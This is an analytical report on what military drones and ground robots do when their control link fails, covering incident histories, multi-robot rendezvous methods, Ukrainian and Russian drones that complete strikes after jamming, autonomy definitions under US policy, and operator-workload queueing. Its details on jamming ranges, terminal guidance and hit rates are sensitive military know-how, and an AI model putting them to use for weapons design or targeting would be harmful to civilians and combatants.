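On August 2, 2010, the U.S. Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the link was lost about 75 minutes after takeoff, and the helicopter should have returned to base. Instead, it flew northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another ground control station, regained control and landed it.

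Accounts of the distance differ, mainly because of a conversion error. FlightGlobal gives "32km (20nm)", but 20 nautical miles is 37 kilometers, or 23 ordinary miles. A Navy captain also gave 23 miles in a statement to Aviation Week, quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* gives 40 miles, but that is the distance that remained between the helicopter and Washington.

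The duration is less certain. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that controllers reprogrammed the helicopter and brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact. Flying 23 miles out and 23 miles back in that time would have required an average speed of 138 miles per hour, so the 20 minutes probably covers only the time without contact.

The accounts also differ slightly on the fallback. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions only an automatic landing, while a Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* described an immediate return to the airfield and then a landing. The commander's version fits the Navy's other statements better.

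According to The Register, a command apparently reached a Navy Fire Scout helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link procedure. The helicopter then abandoned the procedure and flew on. A rear admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a software change to fix the flaw.

Test flights are a poor way to find such a fault, because it appears only when a command arrives almost exactly as the timer runs out. Suppose the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second around that moment, and commands arrive at random about once a minute. Roughly one lost link in 600 would then trigger the fault, and 100 test flights, each with a lost link, would have only about a 15 percent chance of revealing it. The Fire Scout fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Engineers can search for these faults much faster in simulation by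 sending a command at every possible moment before and after the timer expires.

One part of the fallback did work. The helicopter's transponder broadcast the lost-communications code, so air traffic controllers knew that nobody was steering the aircraft.

### The Reaper shot down over Afghanistan

On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed Air Force aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9", which hit a mountainside in the north of the country. There were no reports of civilian injuries.

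More detail came out the following year, when WikiLeaks published Pentagon documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relays The New York Times' account of them. The armed Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E destroyed its engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute, the Reaper's controller regained the link and deliberately steered the aircraft into the mountain.

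Such aircraft usually return to base when the link is lost, which presumably would not have taken the Reaper toward Tajikistan. According to The Register, the Reaper failed to follow its safety protocols. The Air Force announced an investigation but did not give a cause or a remedy in its statement, so it is unclear whether the procedure failed, the crew had programmed an unsuitable route, or the aircraft had some other fault.

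### The Shadow that reached Colorado

A Shadow drone launched from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in early 2017 lost contact with its ground crew soon after it left the catapult. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) reports that it should have returned to its launch site or circled while trying to restore the link. Instead, it turned sharply right, flew into New Mexico and then headed north. About ten days later, a hiker found it in a tree near Denver with a wing missing.

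A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman confirmed that the drone flew essentially the whole 630 miles outside the Army's control, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. *Flying* magazine puts the flight at more than five hours. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* reports that the Army had searched near the launch site and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated there. A Shadow can stay up for eight or nine hours, so searching only near the launch site made sense only if the lost-link procedure had worked or the drone had crashed early.

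If the published procedure applied to this flight, the drone should have come down by parachute about an hour after reaching its holding point. It should also have ended the flight when it left its permitted area. But the parachute does not open more than 2,000 feet above the ground. An officer whose team tracked the drone by radar estimated that it must have flown above 12,000 feet to cross the mountains. That height may not be measured from the ground below, but a drone that climbs too high evidently cannot use its parachute, which is its last safeguard.

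The Army was still investigating when these reports appeared and had announced no change to the Shadow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, contrasted the drone with a soldier lost on a navigation exercise at Fort Huachuca, who would not keep walking to Colorado. A separate device can give a drone a crude equivalent of that common sense if it stores the boundary of the permitted area and ends the flight there. The device would have to work at every altitude the aircraft can reach and share no software with the autopilot.

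Sometimes nobody can tell whether the lost-link procedure worked. On September 4, 2017, a crew in Nevada lost its link to an MQ-1B Predator about 16 hours into a mission and one minute after taking over from another crew, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019). The US Air Force investigation attributed the loss of the aircraft to a broken link that, for unknown reasons, the crew could not restore. Nobody had found the wreckage when the investigation ended. Two weeks before this loss, the crew's wing had permanently lost contact with another Predator, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

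### When a ground vehicle stops

A ground vehicle that loses its link can stop, rather than wander for 600 miles as an aircraft might. But it stops wherever it is. On a single-lane forest track, a stopped truck blocks every vehicle behind it. Near the front line, the enemy may shell the truck or capture it along with its cargo, weapon, maps and radio keys.

In a better procedure, the vehicle would brake first and then take further steps while the link is down. If it can steer itself, it could return to the last wide place it passed and pull off the track. A switch on the outside could let nearby soldiers move it by hand. The vehicle could also lock its weapon and erase its radio keys before the enemy reaches it. Because it cannot reconnect without the keys, it should erase them last, after a much longer timer.

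The Uran-9, a Russian armed ground vehicle about the size of a small tank, had serious link problems in Syria. Its designers intended operators to control it from a command post up to 3 kilometers away. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarizes an April 2018 talk by A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defense ministry institute. He said that among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle effectively only from 300 to 500 meters away. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

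The length of the longer timer matters a great deal here. If the Uran-9 had withdrawn whenever its link had been down for 15 seconds, it might have abandoned its position up to 17 times for breaks that ended by themselves within a minute. With a timer of just over a minute, it would have stayed in position through all 17 and withdrawn only during the two long breaks. But it would also have stood still for a minute each time, which is a long time in a street fight.

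Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, notes that a published video showed the Uran-9 on a large field with few obstacles. A radio that works across 3 kilometers of open field can fail within a few hundred meters when walls block the signal. Bendett is also cautious about the talk, qualifying his discussion of it with "if true." Everything known about these losses of control comes from that one talk, which did not break them down by cause. Jamming, buildings and faulty radios could each have played a part.

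Anisimov's remedies included more secure communication channels and navigation equipment that works without satellites. He also advised armies to use such vehicles only alongside other units, with repair crews close by, because a breakdown would otherwise harm the mission. Soldiers near the vehicle can then protect and recover it if the link is lost, but they give up much of the safety that remote control was supposed to provide.

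Crews in Ukraine face the same choice with their remotely steered ground robots, which can strand their load in the open if the link fails. Waiting for the signal to return may be acceptable when the load is ammunition, but a casualty could die during the wait, so the crew should decide before the robot sets out who will fetch the patient.

A ground robot that loses its link could drive back along its own tracks to the last place where it had a good signal. It has already driven that route, so retracing it takes less judgment than crossing new ground. If the robot lost the link by going behind a building, backing up a few meters should restore it. If an enemy switched on a jammer, the earlier position may have no signal either, so the robot needs a limit on how far it will retreat before it tries something else.

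### Robots that plan when to regain contact

The procedures described so far are designed for unexpected link loss. In a cave or a large building, however, robots may be out of contact most of the time, and a robot that withdrew each time it lost contact would make little progress. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which robots explore without a link and arrange in advance when and where they will next make contact.

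The robots can communicate only at close range, with each other or with their operator. The operator sets a limit, such as 120 seconds, and whatever any robot has discovered must reach the operator within that time. Robots therefore act as couriers. Each has two fixed partners, so that the team forms a ring, and it meets them in turn. At each meeting, the two robots do the following:

1. They merge their maps and compare records of how recent the operator's information about every robot is.
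2. They work out whether one of them has to visit the operator before they meet again.
3. They share out the places still to explore and agree on the time and place of their next meeting.

A meeting has to leave enough time for a robot to carry the news to the operator afterward. Let *t* be the time of the meeting, *d* the driving time from there to the operator, and *L* the limit. Let *s* be the time stamp of the operator's oldest information, meaning the information about the robot on which the operator is least up to date. The plan is acceptable if

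*t* + *d* ≤ *L* + *s*

Suppose information can be at most 120 seconds old when it reaches the operator, and the oldest information dates from second 40. A robot then has to reach the operator by second 160. A meeting at second 110, 45 seconds' drive from the operator, is acceptable because the news can arrive at second 155. The same meeting would be too late if it were 60 seconds away, because the news would arrive at second 170. In that case, the software drops the most costly place from its list of places to explore and looks for an earlier or closer meeting.

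The limit also restricts how far the robots can explore. For *N* robots with a top speed *v* and a radio range *r*, the greatest distance from a stationary operator is at most

(1 − 1/2^*N*) *L v* + *N r*

A single robot has to spend half its time driving back, so it can go only half the distance *L v*, the time limit multiplied by its speed. Six robots that pass information along can reach 98 percent of *L v*. At half a meter per second and a limit of 120 seconds, that is 59 meters instead of 30, not counting the radio range.

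In a simulated office of 50 by 30 meters, six robots with a limit of 120 seconds between reports to the operator explored only 53 percent of the floor, because they spent more and more time driving back to report. With a limit of 240 seconds, they explored the whole floor, but the operator went as long as 232 seconds without news. Allowing the operator to follow the robots helped more. In a simulated cave with a 100-second limit, five robots explored 59 percent of the area when the operator stayed in place and all of it when the operator moved, even at random.

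Tian and colleagues also tested the method on four small robots in a real office. The operator obtained the whole map in 484 seconds after three visits by robots. When each robot explored and returned on its own, the operator received ten visits but only 85 percent of the map. Part of that difference came from letting the operator walk forward, because the team method reached 93.5 percent when the operator stayed still. The operator was a robotics expert, so soldiers under stress might make less use of the option to move.

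*iHERO* deals mainly with requests from the operator to the robots. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) adds requests from robots to operators and allows several operators, each with a team of robots. A robot that needs a decision, for example on whether it has identified an object correctly, sends the question with the next courier. A robot that needs hands-on help can request a continuous link instead. Some of the other robots in its team then leave the ring and line up between it and the operator, close enough together to relay video and steering commands. The rest keep exploring in a smaller ring.

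Two operators, each with two robots, mapped a 100-by-30-meter office in about 2,500 seconds. When one operator asked to steer a robot through a door, the software took 3.1 seconds to plan the relay and the robots took 27 seconds to get into position. In a separate simulation, the request for help came from a robot, and its team took 43 seconds to form the relay.

| Test | Limit | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
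| iHERO, six simulated robots | 120 seconds | 118 seconds |
| iHERO, six simulated robots | 240 seconds | 227 seconds |
| iHERO, four real robots | 120 seconds | 102 seconds |
| MoRoCo, two teams of two real robots | 300 seconds | 287 and 263 seconds |

The limit covers only the trip to the operator, so the request latency also includes the operator's decision time and the return trip. In one iHERO simulation with three robots and a 160-second limit, a robot collected an instruction from the operator at second 134, and the other two received it 42 and 73 seconds later. If a question took the full 160 seconds to arrive and the answer took another 73 to get back, the request latency would be almost four minutes even if the operator decided instantly. An answer that was not ready when the courier left would have to wait for the next courier.

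A four-minute wait is usually acceptable for a question about the route but not for permission to fire, so a weapon would need the relay's continuous link or would have to hold its fire. Some weapons can complete an attack without any link.

Information can also reach the operator later than the limit allows when a robot breaks down and the team has to close the gap it leaves. A robot whose partner misses a meeting has to decide how long to wait, which is the timer problem again. In a simulation with six robots, one broke down at second 263. Its partner waited 40 seconds at the meeting place, gave up at second 305 and sent a message around the ring, but the team did not close the gap until second 398.

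Neither method has been tested against an enemy who jams the short-range radios or attacks the robots. Tian and colleagues tested them in offices and simulations. To deliver its messages, every robot stores a schedule of meetings and the operator's expected position. Anyone who captured a robot and read its memory would therefore know where to wait for the others.

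## Attacks that continue after the link is jammed

A surveillance drone that loses its link can fly home or circle until the signal returns. Neither is much use to a small attack drone in Ukraine, which has enough battery for only one short flight and often loses its link seconds before it reaches the target. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now equip many of these drones with software that completes the attack without the operator.

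### Why the link fails near the target

CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone companies, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large installations disrupt radio over wide areas, while portable jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment. An operator can therefore have clear video while the drone crosses kilometers of open country, then lose it just short of the target. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially once the drone descends to attack.

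Satellite links can fail at the same point. The Hornet, an American fixed-wing attack drone, can stay in contact with its operator through Starlink, but the signal may drop during a sharp turn or steep dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, described this problem in an interview that 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) summarizes.

At 100 km/h, a drone covers 250 meters in nine seconds. With a 15-second link-loss timer like the Shadow's, it would hit or miss its target before the timer ran out. If drones turned back when they lost the link, any vehicle with a portable jammer could also send them all home. Designers therefore made the onboard software continue the attack after the link is lost.

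### From marking a target to impact

CSIS describes the sequence for VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies the drone to the area by video, finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software steers the drone toward the chosen point. The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts, and the drone continues alone if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports on a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone does this.

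The software takes over steering when the pilot locks on to a target, which may be well before the link fails. Losing the link does not change how the drone flies, but nobody can intervene afterwards.

This kind of guidance spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, still believed neither side was using AI drones at scale. The article covers Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks. Some drones lost their signal, continued along a programmed route and struck their target aircraft. The commentary site Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for small drones and 2026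 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

Russia's most common example is the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target, and the drone keeps flying toward it if the signal breaks. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) states that all mass-produced versions have this function and that Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. The Molniya's software follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a bus.

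Outsiders often can't tell from a video whether a person or a computer flew a drone's final approach. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian drone, described an AI feature that takes over at that stage. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone concluded from the Lancet's maneuvers that a human was probably steering it.

### How often these drones hit

CSIS collected the following figures in its interviews.

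| System | Reported performance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones flown by hand | 10–15% of missions succeed | Frontline operators |
| The same drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Frontline operators |
| Drones that steer themselves to the target | 70–80% | Military units and companies |
| ZIR, a guidance kit | Locks on from 1 km, hits within about 90 cm | Manufacturer |
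| VGI-9 | Hits targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Drone manufacturers |

A crew needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit if 15 percent of them hit, and 1.3 if 75 percent do. This reduction explains why units want the software even where jamming is light.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. CSIS calls it three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent it would be seven- or eightfold, and compared with the best pilots it might be less than 1.5-fold. All these rates are estimates from people who fly or sell the drones, and the interviewees counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target as good enough. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

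Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions reports of misses when the Hornet's automatic lock did not allow for small obstacles. The article gives an average distance of 300 to 500 meters for acquiring a target, well short of what ZIR's manufacturer claims for ZIR.

Analysts counted 130 strikes by medium-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. This shows that the drones matter militarily, but a hit rate cannot be calculated without the number of launches.

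### Who chose the target

Because the US definition depends on who selected the target, losing the link does not by itself change a drone's status.

| What the operator chose before the link failed | What the software does afterward | Status under the US definition |
|---|---|---|
| One particular target | Follows and hits that target | Semi-autonomous |
| Only an area or a type of target | Selects a target | Autonomous, unless the choice amounts to a "specific target group" |
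| One particular target, which the software then replaces | Selects another target | Autonomous if designed to do this; otherwise a malfunction |

A drone that follows the particular truck its pilot marked works much like a fire-and-forget missile, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Molniya also fits this category, despite its crude software, because the operator designates the target.

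**An area or a type of target.** It can be hard to tell from outside whether a drone selects its own target, as with the Hornet. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can select a Russian truck without any connection to its pilot, though he says the exact role of AI is unclear (Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* cites a German report that the software highlights objects and an operator approves the strike.

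An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps gave an explanation that fits both accounts. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, the officer says that units receive sections of road and send drones there in "hunting mode". The officer says the drones can find, recognize and attack a vehicle without an operator, but corps policy is that an operator decides. Just Security treats a weapon as fully autonomous if it is both "able and authorized" to select and engage targets by itself. By that definition, Azov's Hornets are semi-autonomous because corps policy doesn't authorize them to attack without an operator's decision, although they are able to.

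The order matters most when the link fails before the operator has approved anything, and the officer did not say what the drone does in that case. If it abandons the attack, a human still selects every target, but if it keeps searching for a target to attack, it is an autonomous weapon for the rest of that flight.

Some attacks have used drones with no operator link to jam. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software chose the final target. Ukrainian experts reported that the drone had a camera but no antenna, that none of the roughly six drones in its group sent radio signals, and that the code showed what kinds of objects it would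 attack. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed two similar wrecks, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

How to classify this attack depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, a human selected it and the software only chose where to hit, but if it was a propane tank, the software selected it. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The deaths may therefore have resulted from a human decision to attack a gas station, followed by a steering error that no pilot could correct.

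Bondar thinks that Russia's V2U drone probably chooses its own targets without an operator. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so no operator could have chosen their targets in flight. Bondar also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. That incident is weaker evidence, because V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator might have ordered the change.

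Ukraine has tested drones with at least as much autonomy. The ten drones in the 2024 attack near Bakhmut had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026). Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths so far.

If a pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and a second truck drives across the drone's view, software that follows contrast and movement may switch to the second truck. The US definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers those "intended" to engage only selected targets, so this mistake does not make the drone autonomous, even though it attacks a truck that nobody chose.

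The word "intended" is less convincing the more often the tracker makes this error. If tests showed that it switched vehicles in one attack out of five, a commander who used it on a busy road would know that it regularly selected targets itself. There seems to be no publicly available figure for how often trackers switch vehicles in combat.

Software that looks for another vehicle when it loses the first is different, because it selects a target by design. The weapon might still count as semi-autonomous if the operator had selected a particular convoy and the software switched only between trucks in it. Outside such a group, the software would be selecting targets that no operator had chosen, which the US Department of Defense ruled out in 2012 for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The department's 2023 directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons, including those modified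 from non-autonomous ones, so a software update alone could trigger a review.

### What the operator loses

In all these cases, the operator can no longer call off the attack. How much this matters depends on how far the drone still has to fly.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian pilots may face signal delays of two to three seconds. If the delay is 2.5 seconds and the pilot takes 1.5 seconds to react, an order to turn away takes effect four seconds after a civilian comes into view. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 110 meters in that time, so even with a working link, the pilot cannot stop the attack if the civilian appears in the last 110 meters. If jamming begins 250 meters from the target, the pilot loses about five seconds in which an abort was still possible. If the link fails right after the drone locks on at one kilometer, the pilot loses 32 seconds. A child running at 4 meters per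 second covers 20 meters in five seconds and 128 meters in 32.

The pilot can't see whether the tracker is still on the right object, or correct it if it isn't. Afterward, nobody knows what the drone hit unless another drone was watching, so the crew may attack a wreck again or report a success that never happened. The Pentagon's directive, which Scharre (2023) annotates, requires weapon interfaces to give operators transparent feedback on the system's status, but that feedback can't get through a jammed link.

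Software could take over part of the pilot's role if it recognized civilians. ZIR can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, according to its maker. A drone with that ability could in principle turn away when a civilian car pulled up beside its target, but the company describes the ability as a way to find and hit targets. The Molniya's tracker cannot recognize a civilian car.

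A lock could also expire, like the approvals to fire discussed earlier. A drone that lost its link five seconds before reaching a howitzer in an empty field would continue, while one that lost it half a minute before reaching a truck in a town would break off. The designers would then have to decide where a drone that breaks off should come down, since its warhead would still be live.

A working link protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. The Institute for the Study of War points out that live video should let pilots take more care, yet Russian pilots have hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

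### Arguments for and against continuing

The military argument for continuing an attack is strongest when the pilot has just chosen a vehicle to hit. The pilot has already judged the target and committed the drone, and losing the link a few seconds later does not make that judgment wrong. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and armies have used homing missiles without a link for decades. A drone that hits the target its pilot marked may also endanger fewer bystanders than one that loses control and falls nearby.

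Armies also want the software for reasons other than jamming. The Azov officer estimated that jamming makes up only about 10 percent of Russia's effort against drones, and ranked it behind measures such as nets, interceptors and people with shotguns. The officer said the software also helps with navigation and identification. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that it lets one operator control more drones, which matters to an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

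The main legal objection is that an operator who has lost the video feed cannot see when an attack must be stopped. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. Supporters can reply that operators do not break this rule by failing to react to something they cannot see. But the operator knows before locking on that the link may fail, so the decision has to allow for whatever could enter the danger area in the meantime, and a lock that would be reasonable on an empty road may be unlawful on a street with a school.

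Letting the software choose the target is harder to defend, because no human has judged it. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, analysts objected that such weapons let machines interpret the laws of war and decide which targets are legitimate (Semafor, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The United States has not banned autonomous weapons, and Horowitz stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

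The two practices are technically similar, since only a unit's policy keeps Azov's drones from selecting targets on their own. A commander who is losing most drones before the operator can approve a target would have a strong reason to change that policy. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

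### Keeping the operator connected by cable

A fiber-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jamming doesn't affect them and the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moments. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 20 kilometers of cable, so the delay comes mainly from the camera, the screen and the pilot. These drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, when Russia used them against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region (Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*).

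The range of a fiber-optic drone depends on the length of its cable. Most Ukrainian units fly them 15 to 25 kilometers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometers, but Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones* describes that length as uncommon and unreliable. Pilots also keep some cable in reserve for maneuvering, so a 20-kilometer reel may allow a mission of only 16 to 18 kilometers. Azov's modified drones attack supply roads up to 250 kilometers away, which is too far for any of these cables.

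The cable reel makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, and therefore easier to shoot down, as Samuel Bendett explains in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. A longer cable also leaves less weight for the warhead, and bad weather can cause problems (UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*). The cable can snag and can also be visible, according to DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025), so an engineer at the manufacturer Technohawk exaggerated in saying that it makes a drone undetectable (The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare*, 2026).

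For a target within about 20 kilometers, a fiber-optic cable gives an army much of the benefit of onboard guidance and leaves the decision to the pilot. However, an officer of Ukraine's Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda that the state directly provides at most about a third of the fiber-optic drones that units need. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* quotes a prediction that armies will move faster toward partial autonomy as these drones become scarcer.

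A fiber-optic drone's cable can also break in flight. The pilot then loses both the picture and the controls, and a drone without onboard guidance will probably crash. If the makers add a target lock as a backup, the drone can continue its attack after the cable breaks, and the pilot will be unable to call it off.

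## How operator overload lengthens the wait for an answer

An operator who supervises several vehicles can take minutes to answer a request even when the link works perfectly. The operator may be busy with another vehicle or not have noticed that anything is wrong. Both delays tend to grow as each operator takes on more vehicles, which limits how many staff an army can save this way.

### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

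Fan-out is an estimate of the largest number of vehicles that one operator can supervise effectively. It depends on two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Once the operator has helped a vehicle, it needs nothing more for the length of its neglect time, and in that time the operator can help *NT*/*IT* others. Adding the original vehicle gives

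fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If each vehicle can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can supervise 11.

This assumes that the vehicles need help one after another at perfect intervals and that the operator works every minute of the mission. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, made the estimate more realistic by adding waiting time, *WT*:

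fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If a vehicle waits an average of 1 minute for help, fan-out falls from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

They distinguish three types of waiting, which roughly match the deciding, queueing and noticing times in request latency:

- Interaction wait: the operator is working on the vehicle's problem but has not yet sent a solution. The formula already counts this as part of interaction time.
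- Queue wait: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Situation-awareness wait: the operator has not noticed the problem. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

The formula gives only a rough upper limit. It counts waiting time as operator time, which it often isn't. In the example with six vehicles, the operator works for six minutes of each 12-minute cycle. Waiting time is also an input to the formula, although it depends on the number of vehicles.

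### Why waits grow sharply near full workload

Queueing theory can estimate the wait from the workload. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the general approach, which treats supervision as a flow of tasks through a system. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and one operator answers them in order. The time per answer varies randomly (following an exponential distribution) around an average of *s*. Let *ρ* be the operator's utilization, meaning the share of time spent busy. Then

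mean queue wait = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

When an operator is busy 70 percent of the time, a request waits, on average, 2.3 times as long as it takes to answer one. At 90 percent, it waits 9 times as long. The wait grows because the operator can only clear a backlog in spare time, which shrinks from 30 percent to 10 percent.

The table assumes that an answer takes 30 seconds on average.

| Operator busy | Mean wait before the operator starts | Requests still waiting after 30 seconds |
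|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 30% |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 52% |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 81% |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 90% |

These waits could leave an operator no time to veto an action. If the machine acts 30 seconds after sending its message, an operator who is busy 90 percent of the time and takes messages in order will open only about one in five messages in time.

In a real fleet, the queue cannot grow without limit, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer usually sends no further requests. The next table accounts for this and uses the earlier averages of 10 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time, with both times varying randomly.

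| Vehicles | Operator busy | Mean queue wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 seconds |
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 2.1 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 4.6 minutes |

With the 11 vehicles that the original formula allows, each request waits more than two minutes, even though the operator is idle 16 percent of the time. This happens because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and sometimes not at all. These figures assume that the operator notices every request immediately.

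Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This limit comes from how people cope with work, since the queueing formula has no threshold at 70 percent. In the example, a 70 percent limit would allow eight vehicles.

### The experiment with four strike aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured all three types of waiting in the earlier simulation where each operator managed four aircraft and the veto design scored well. The 12 participants used the aircraft to attack enemy air defenses at set times. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions. The quieter session had seven unexpected events that could require a new plan, such as a new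 target or a system failure, and the busier one had 13.

The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. The researchers split the participants into four groups of three, each with a different level of automation:

- Manual: a table of targets and times, with a column showing the next expected action. The operator gave the orders to arm and fire.
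- Passive: the same information as a color-coded timeline.
- Active: the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on how to relieve them.
- Super-active: the timeline, plus a veto design. The computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

| Type of waiting | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
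| Queue | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Problem not noticed | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

Each figure is the total waiting time per session, averaged over all 24 sessions. In half an hour, aircraft spent more than four minutes waiting because nobody had noticed a problem, and about half a minute waiting because the operator was busy with another aircraft. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire, which left an aircraft circling over its target, or failed to redirect one before it flew into a threat area. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

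Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89. Part of this correlation arises because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

The researchers then put the times from the busier sessions into both fan-out formulas. Counting the waits lowered the estimated number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest with the veto design, where the computer fired the weapons but the operators still had to notice when an aircraft needed a new route. These estimates are calculations, because every participant had four aircraft throughout and the experiment did not test how many they could have handled.

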